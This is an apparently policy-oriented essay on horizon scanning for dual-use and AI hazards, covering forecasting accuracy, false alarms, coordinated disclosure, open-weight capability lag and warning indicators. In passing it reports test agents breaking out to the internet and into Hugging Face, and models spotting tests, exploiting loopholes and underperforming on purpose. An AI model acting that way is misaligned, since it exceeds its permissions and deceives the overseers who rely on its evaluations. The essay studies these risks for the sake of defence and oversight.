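In *Ten Years On*, William Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the 15 topics from their first annual conservation horizon scan, in 2009. According to Wintle and colleagues, the reviewers summarised what had happened to each topic, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored the change in its importance. Five topics had become prominent, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

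Eleven out of 15 is a good result, and some of the topics were not yet widely known. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77 per cent of respondents had not heard of the microplastics issue and 54 per cent had not heard of synthetic meat. But the reviewers were judging their own group's choices, and they had no list of rejected topics to compare them with. If most of the rejected topics also grew, the scanners showed little skill. The reviewers also did not look for important issues that the scan had missed.

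Military forecasts did about as well in a study by two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each prediction. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

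This was a lenient test. A prediction counted as true if the technology existed by 2020 in any developed country, whether fully tested, on sale or in experimental use. The forecaster did not have to get the year right or say who would use the technology. One of the 81 predictions was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Even if that was entirely correct, it would not have helped Saudi commanders decide which way to point their radars. Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted.

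Accuracy falls sharply when the date matters. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked predictions made at least ten years ahead in 16 documents on subjects from population to space technology. She and her colleagues could verify 435 of them. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, it succeeded only if the event happened close enough to the predicted year:

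|actual year − predicted year| ≤ 0.3 × years ahead

By this rule, 152 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded, which was better than guessing. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those based on expert opinion. This gap is less informative than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one study published in 1964, and half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report.

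Mullins found no clear loss of accuracy in longer-range forecasts. The rule for judging accuracy may explain this, since it allows an error of three years either way for a ten-year forecast but nine years for a thirty-year one. An earlier study that Mullins worked on, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), did find that the time horizon affected accuracy. Kott and Perconti give its success rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones.

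Two of these studies judged forecasts from the same book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967). A panel of technologists and futurists rated fewer than half of the book's 100 likely innovations as good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Mullins checked 32 of the book's forecasts and counted 12 successes, or 37.5 per cent. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the computer and communications forecasts correct, however, which is consistent with Kott and Perconti's higher score for information technologies.

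The studies suggest that experts are fairly good at predicting what technology will be able to do, especially with information, but poor at predicting when it will be able to do it. This matches the mostly late results of the 2018 AI forecasts. None of the studies measured whether anyone can foresee misuse.

*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 25 AI research topics that were well established in 2024 and searched older papers for their precursors, lines of work that were rare at first and then grew quickly. Two of the researchers checked the candidates and settled on 66. Seven of the 25 topics had no precursor that passed this check, so even a topic that becomes important may give no weak signal of this kind beforehand.

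They then gave AI systems the name of each topic and asked for its precursors, using only evidence available by the end of 2023. The score combined precision, the share of a system's suggestions that were right, with recall, the share of the precursors that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best system scored 10.1 per cent. With lists of ten suggestions, the best result was 18.5 per cent of the precursors found. More searching helped only up to a point. The marking was strict, since a sensible suggestion counted as wrong if it was too broad or missing from the list of 66. But the systems had information about which topics would become important, which a real scanner lacks.

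### Warnings that have not come true

Some of the most alarming dual-use warnings have not come true. No terrorist group is known to have spread chemicals from a drone, more than 30 years after Aum Shinrikyo planned to. No one is known to have used a virus built from its published sequence in an attack either, although researchers built poliovirus this way in 2002.

Neither warning had a deadline, so both could still come true. The warnings about deepfakes in the 2020 American presidential election had a deadline and were false alarms. The 2018 "WannaLaugh" scenario was also a false alarm if its five-year horizon counts as a deadline. A warning without a deadline can never become a false alarm, which makes vague forecasters look better than precise ones.

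Safeguards also make useful warnings harder to count. If a warning led governments and DNA suppliers to adopt safeguards that discouraged someone from building a virus, it was useful, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a warning about a danger that never existed.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner in the European Environment Agency's second volume on early warnings, covers 88 cases in which critics accused regulators of acting on a health or environmental danger that was not real. About a third turned out to be real risks, the evidence on another third was still unsettled, and only four were false alarms.

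Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count is good evidence that critics exaggerate how common false alarms are, but it does not mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are wrong. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and there was strong evidence that the danger was absent. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although anyone scanning for early signs who believed the claim would have been wrong.

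One of the four shows that small incidents can mislead too. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came. Before the programme failed, about 40 million people received the vaccine, and some died as a result.

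Officials had a reasonable argument, because every known new strain had caused a major epidemic. But before 1976 scientists may well have noticed new strains mainly when they caused epidemics. If so, the officials were relying on a record that left out strains that had caused no major harm.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* distinguishes signals, the clues that point to the real danger, from noise, the clues that point elsewhere. In 1941 several American agencies each had some of the signals. Some were lost among signs that Japan would advance south or into Siberia, and bureaucracy and secrecy delayed others.

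Copple recounts that at 7:02 on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, about an hour before it began, radar operators on Oahu reported aircraft approaching the island. The officer on duty took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them. The radar reading was accurate and specific about time and place, but it was consistent with both American bombers and an attack.

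An attacker can also create noise. From the late 1960s Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, so Israeli analysts grew used to seeing troops there. In 1973 Egypt announced the release of 20,000 reservists shortly before it attacked. The people behind the Islamic State's purchases and Stuxnet did the same on a smaller scale, using aliases for the orders and a fake advertising agency for the malware's internet domain.

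People take clues more seriously when they fit what they already expect. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book blames "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on familiar dangers instead of likely ones. In 1973, Israeli intelligence watched for signs that Egypt was preparing a bombing campaign, because Egyptian doctrine called for one, but Egypt sent ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. In 2019, Saudi defences mainly faced the directions from which commanders expected an attack.

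Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor is that officials overlooked clear signs among many others. Dahl objects that the real failure was a lack of specific intelligence, and his explanation fits some of the dual-use cases better. Iran, for example, had no known sign of Stuxnet to overlook. The IBACS orders are closer to Wohlstetter's account, because the evidence was spread over at least nine sellers. English hospitals fit neither account, since they had a precise alert in March 2017 and many did not act on it.

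### Why a good indicator gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a payment company has a million customers who buy drone parts, and 100 of them are buying for armed groups. The company writes a rule that flags repeated identical orders sent to an address near a war zone. The rule catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other customers.

| | Buying for an armed group | Innocent customers | Total |
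|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

These figures are invented, and few real rules would be as good. Even so, only 90 of the 10,089 flagged customers, or about 0.9 per cent, are buying for an armed group. The rest are false alarms, because innocent customers far outnumber the others. A flag is still informative, since it raises the chance that a customer is buying for an armed group from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112.

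A second rule can help a great deal. Suppose the company also checks for false names, and this check flags 80 per cent of the dangerous customers and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. If the two rules are independent, 72 dangerous customers and about 100 innocent ones trigger both, so the chance that a customer flagged twice is dangerous rises to 42 per cent.

But the rules may not be independent. A small dealer near the border might have ordinary business reasons both to place repeated orders and to use several trading names. If 20 per cent of the innocent customers flagged by the first rule also trigger the second, about 2,000 of them remain, and the chance falls to 3.5 per cent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which returns to Pearl Harbor, treats an analyst's choice between warning now and waiting in a similar way. The analyst starts with the probability of each scenario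 and updates it as signals arrive, allowing for correlation between them.

### When a false alarm is cheap

A high rate of false alarms is not a decisive objection to acting on a sign, because the cost of each one depends on the response. If *p* is the chance that a flag is correct, *B* the damage that the response would prevent in that case and *C* the cost of responding, then responding is worthwhile when:

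p × B > C

In the payment company's case, the same weak flag could justify a phone call to each flagged customer but not a police investigation. If each call cost $5, calling all 10,089 customers would cost about $50,000, or $560 for each dangerous customer on the list. If each investigation cost $10,000, the total would be about $101 million, or $1.1 million for each dangerous customer.

A cheap response is useful only if it works, and the American seller's extra questions did not stop Lashkar-e-Taiba's buyer from getting his autopilot. If a phone call stops only one dangerous buyer in 20, the cost of stopping one rises from $560 to about $11,200. These figures also leave out burdens on people outside the company, such as the annoyance to 9,999 innocent customers.

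The choice in 1976 was harder because avoiding the vaccine's risks meant responding more slowly. One member of the vaccine committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have saved little of the money set aside for production, but it would have spared people the injections and the deaths that followed some of them. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues thought that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before large outbreaks began. Storing the vaccine would have been the better choice as things turned out, but if the virus had spread quickly that autumn, the delay might have led to many deaths.

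Copple argues that military planners should prepare to act on ambiguous warning instead of waiting for certainty. Before 1973 Israel expected 48 hours of clear notice to call up its reserves, and it ordered only a partial call-up on the morning of the attack. Her advice is sound for steps a government can repeat and reverse, but it is harder to follow when each alarm means calling up an army, particularly if the opponent can cause an alarm every year by holding an exercise.

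Some precautions help even if the warning is wrong. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls a forecast successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. By that standard, a company that heard about voice cloning in 2017 and began calling back to check unusual payment requests would have benefited even if no criminal had ever cloned a voice, because calling back also stops impostors who imitate someone without the technology.

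## What the record implies for AI horizon scanning

Calling back to check a payment takes so little effort that a company hardly needs to know how reliable the warning was. Many precautions against AI hazards are far more expensive. A developer that holds back a model for three months may lose customers to a competitor, so it will want to know how strong the evidence is before agreeing to the delay.

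### Who scans for AI hazards now

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well leading models can hack since 2023, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs similar tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually require at least ten years' experience in security. In the other, it attacks a simulated company network. One such attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

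Outside evaluators sometimes get access to models that the public cannot use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of AI agents inside those companies acting against their developers' intentions. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI automating research, and published its original review, a revised version and a list of the differences. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for external testing.

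Other horizon scanners survey existing evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues with contributions from more than 100 experts, assesses research published before December 2025. The OECD review of 129 scanning exercises covers technology in general, including quantum technologies and bioengineering, and draws on Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, a synthesis of 64 published scans. In July 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for AI in 2030. In the most extreme, AI systems with hidden goals run critical services. The office told departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which scenario was approaching, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

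Surveys help governments set priorities, but they are too slow to give early warning. The safety report came out in February 2026, and two months later, two new models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured.

Incident databases and developers' threat reports cover harm that has already begun. They depend on somebody noticing the harm, recognising that AI was involved and choosing to report it. Bengio and colleagues find that so few incidents get reported that it is hard to tell how well current safeguards work.

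### What differs from the earlier cases

AI developers can deliberately produce an early sign by testing a model for a dangerous ability before they release it. The Aurora experiment tested one generator, but developers can repeat their tests on every new model. After the H5N1 bird flu result, the White House took six months to write a policy, but AI developers can decide before a test how they will respond to the result. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents setting out such plans, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's, for example, commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until adequate safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with specific alert thresholds.

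A model can also spread much faster than a drone or a virus sample. If its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people all over the world can download it within a day. A developer that runs a model only on computers it controls can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things to copies of a model whose weights it has published. EternalBlue spread in the same way after the Shadow Brokers published it. Microsoft's patch removed the flaw EternalBlue needed, but no patch protects every program against a model that is good at finding new flaws.

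The developer is often the first to see a warning sign, because its internal models tend to be more capable than anything outsiders can test. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged its misbehaving agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The National Security Agency likewise knew about EternalBlue before outsiders did. In both cases, the outcome depended on what the people who knew first did with the information.

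### Coordinated disclosure

A proposal from June 2024, based partly on interviews with 66 experts, would give those people an office to tell. It adapts a practice from cybersecurity, in which researchers report a flaw privately so that the software maker can fix it before attackers hear about it. "Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities" would do the same for abilities such as designing a pathogen, breaking into computers or evading human control. It works as follows:

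1. A finder discovers that a model has such an ability. The finder may be the developer, an outside evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it on a standard form to a coordinator, ideally a US government office. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to a working group, led by an agency that already deals with that kind of danger.
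4. The group checks the finding, while the developer tightens security and restricts access to the model.
5. Companies and agencies protect the likely targets, in some cases with the help of the model itself, before the ability becomes widely known or available.

In the proposal's hypothetical example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency confirms the result, and other agencies use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little. The proposal puts the coordinator's initial budget at about $8 million a year, for 100 to 1,000 reports.

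Parts of this system exist. AISI, CAISI and METR act as finders. The European Union's AI Act and a California law require developers to share some information about risks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps companies exchange it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. As of August 2026, the framework did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

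The main thing missing is a central coordinator to sort reports and pass them on. The proposal for one would have built on a reporting duty in a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress has not created a coordinator since. A developer with a worrying result can still call an agency it knows, but the warning may not reach a power company or a DNA supplier.

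### How long an ability takes to spread

The proposal's example gives defenders a year, but recent measurements suggest they would have much less. AISI compared open-weight models with closed models released earlier. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

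The latest figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed closed models by six to seven months in hacking. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not reliably show that the lag has grown since AISI's measurement.

Estimates for general ability vary even more. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Across 17 sets of test questions, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, which would make open models look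 closer on public tests than they are.

For a hacking ability, the lag can stand in for lead time:

Usable lead time = open-weight lag − response time

Suppose a closed model is released that is very good at finding flaws, and defenders use it to check their own software. The software makers then need time to write patches, and their customers need time to install them. The table allows 66 days for writing patches, the longest Microsoft can have taken to patch EternalBlue if it learned of the flaw after the January 2017 listing. For installing them, it uses the same figures as for WannaCry, 3 days for a prepared organisation and 87 for an unprepared one. The total response time is therefore 69 days for a prepared organisation and 153 for an unprepared one.

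| Open-weight lag | In days | Usable lead time if prepared | Usable lead time if unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 183 to 213 | +114 to +144 days | +30 to +60 days |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, July 2026) | 122 to 213 | +53 to +144 days | −31 to +60 days |
| 3 to 3½ months (half of Epoch AI's figure) | 91 to 107 | +22 to +38 days | −62 to −46 days |

At the latest measured lag, even an unprepared organisation would finish a month or two early. If the lag halved, an unprepared organisation would finish about two months late, and a prepared one would finish only three to five weeks early.

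The response times are the least reliable part of the example. They leave out the time needed to find the flaws. If Microsoft actually took seven months to write its patch, even a prepared organisation would finish slightly too late with a seven-month lag. But defenders who got access to the closed model a month before its release would gain a month in every row.

The lag shows roughly when attackers will be able to misuse a capability without a developer monitoring them, not when the first attack will happen. Criminals can misuse a closed model as soon as it goes on sale, as the extortionist who used Claude Code did, but the developer can then detect them and cut them off.

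The warning may be shorter still for flaws that developers have already fixed. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent users the update. Users cannot install an update they have not received, so the software maker has to release it as soon as the fix becomes public.

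### Rules for indicators

An indicator is useful only if somebody watches it and knows what to do when it changes. The table gives invented examples based on the earlier cases.

| Indicator | Owner | Threshold | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag in hacking | Government AI institute | Under five months | Cybersecurity agency shortens patching deadlines; hospitals isolate machines they cannot patch |
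| Test agents reach the internet without permission | Developer's head of security | One confirmed case | Stop all the runs; restart only after another team has checked the repair |
| An image tool undresses real people | Platform's safety team | First confirmed complaint | Switch off image editing until a filter works |
| AI helps novices with laboratory work | Health ministry | A trial whose whole confidence interval shows a benefit | Stricter checks on customers who order DNA |

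The threshold should leave at least as much time as the response takes. Five months' warning, or about 153 days, leaves the unprepared organisation in the earlier example no time to spare. A response that needs a new law requires a much earlier threshold, and so probably a vaguer sign.

The owner must have the authority to act. The staff on duty who saw the alert about OpenAI's agents judged that the test could continue. A written rule to stop the test after one confirmed case would have removed the need for that judgement. It would also have stopped some harmless tests, but restarting a test is easy.

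Somebody also has to check that people act on warnings. English hospitals received accurate alerts in 2017, but before the WannaCry attack nobody had formally asked whether they had followed them. An AI institute that issues a warning could list the organisations it expects to act, ask each to reply by a set date and inspect a sample. The inspections are necessary because organisations may reply without data to support their answers, as happened with the Aurora vulnerabilities.

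Developers should search their old records again whenever a new kind of incident comes to light. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to look, and its first search missed one. Developers should therefore keep their test records, which raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations. Old models also need new tests, because better tools or extra training can bring out abilities that a model did not show at release. Retesting matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

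Finally, scanners should watch small harms as closely as large ones. Small incidents supplied four of the nine actionable warnings in the earlier cases, more than any other source, but AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of the frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, while only a minority mention risks such as child sexual exploitation. Their summary of xAI's framework lists weapons and loss of control but not sexual images, which xAI's Grok then produced on a huge scale. Watching for catastrophes is reasonable, since one could outweigh all the smaller harms combined, but small harms are easier to count, and counting them early gives later figures a baseline. The FBI's 2025 figure for AI-related complaints has no such baseline.

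### Sudden jumps

Tests measure what a model can do now, but the next model may be far more capable. Two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, jumped ahead in April 2026. AISI cautions that its lag figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 19 days later.

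Test results can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, and that in some experiments they have performed below their true ability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the results. AISI's simulated networks have no staff defending them, so a model's success there may overstate the danger to a well-guarded company. AISI's figures for open-weight models probably understate the danger slightly, because it did not try to get the best performance from those models.

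Testing is still useful, even though these are good reasons not to treat a test as a forecast. AISI's tests did detect the April jump. If a test reveals a dangerous ability on the day a closed model is released, defenders have until open-weight models catch up to prepare, and a test during training gives them longer. Developers can allow for jumps by acting when a model nears a threshold, before it crosses, though this will mean restricting some models unnecessarily.

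### Secrecy and commercial interest

OpenAI gave METR extensive access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw text of its reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Even if they changed nothing, an evaluator that needs a company's approval has a reason to word its findings tactfully.

METR partly addressed the problem of secrecy in its *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can therefore judge how much the secrecy matters without seeing the withheld information, though they still have to trust METR.

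Developers have understandable reasons to say little. A report could reveal trade secrets, damage the company's reputation or expose it to legal action. Publicity can also help attackers, as the critical article about DeepNude did by advertising the program. But too much secrecy keeps a warning from the people who need it, as it did after the Aurora test.

Deadlines for sharing warnings would help. A 2022 US law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. A similar limit for dangerous test results would prevent a developer from delaying its report until after a product launch. The coordinator could also have a deadline for telling defenders what to protect, even if it withheld the details of the AI's ability.

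### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people to suffer avoidable harm. Some rules have already become outdated. Several governments decide which models need extra scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them, but developers have since learned to improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer.

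In hindsight, the American government acted too early on swine flu in 1976 and too late on faked sexual images, two of the earlier cases.

The dilemma is hardest for open-weight models. A developer can release a delayed model later but cannot take back published weights, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence for releasing a model than for delaying it. But delay also postpones the benefits of open models. Hospitals and companies can run them without sending their data to anyone, and researchers can study them freely. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. A delay by one developer also achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model a few months later.

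Most other measures are easier to reverse, so governments can match them to the strength of the evidence, as Ansoff advised companies to do. A single worrying test result justifies repeating the test and asking hospitals which machines they cannot patch. If a second team confirms the result, a short delay in releasing the model may be worthwhile. A permanent ban requires much better evidence, because it will be hard to lift if the danger turns out to be small.

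An expiry date helps prevent a bad measure from becoming entrenched if people keep to it. The 60-day pause that influenza researchers announced in January 2012 lasted about a year, and American officials spent more than 14 months on a pathogen policy due in 120 days. An order to delay an AI model should therefore state what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.
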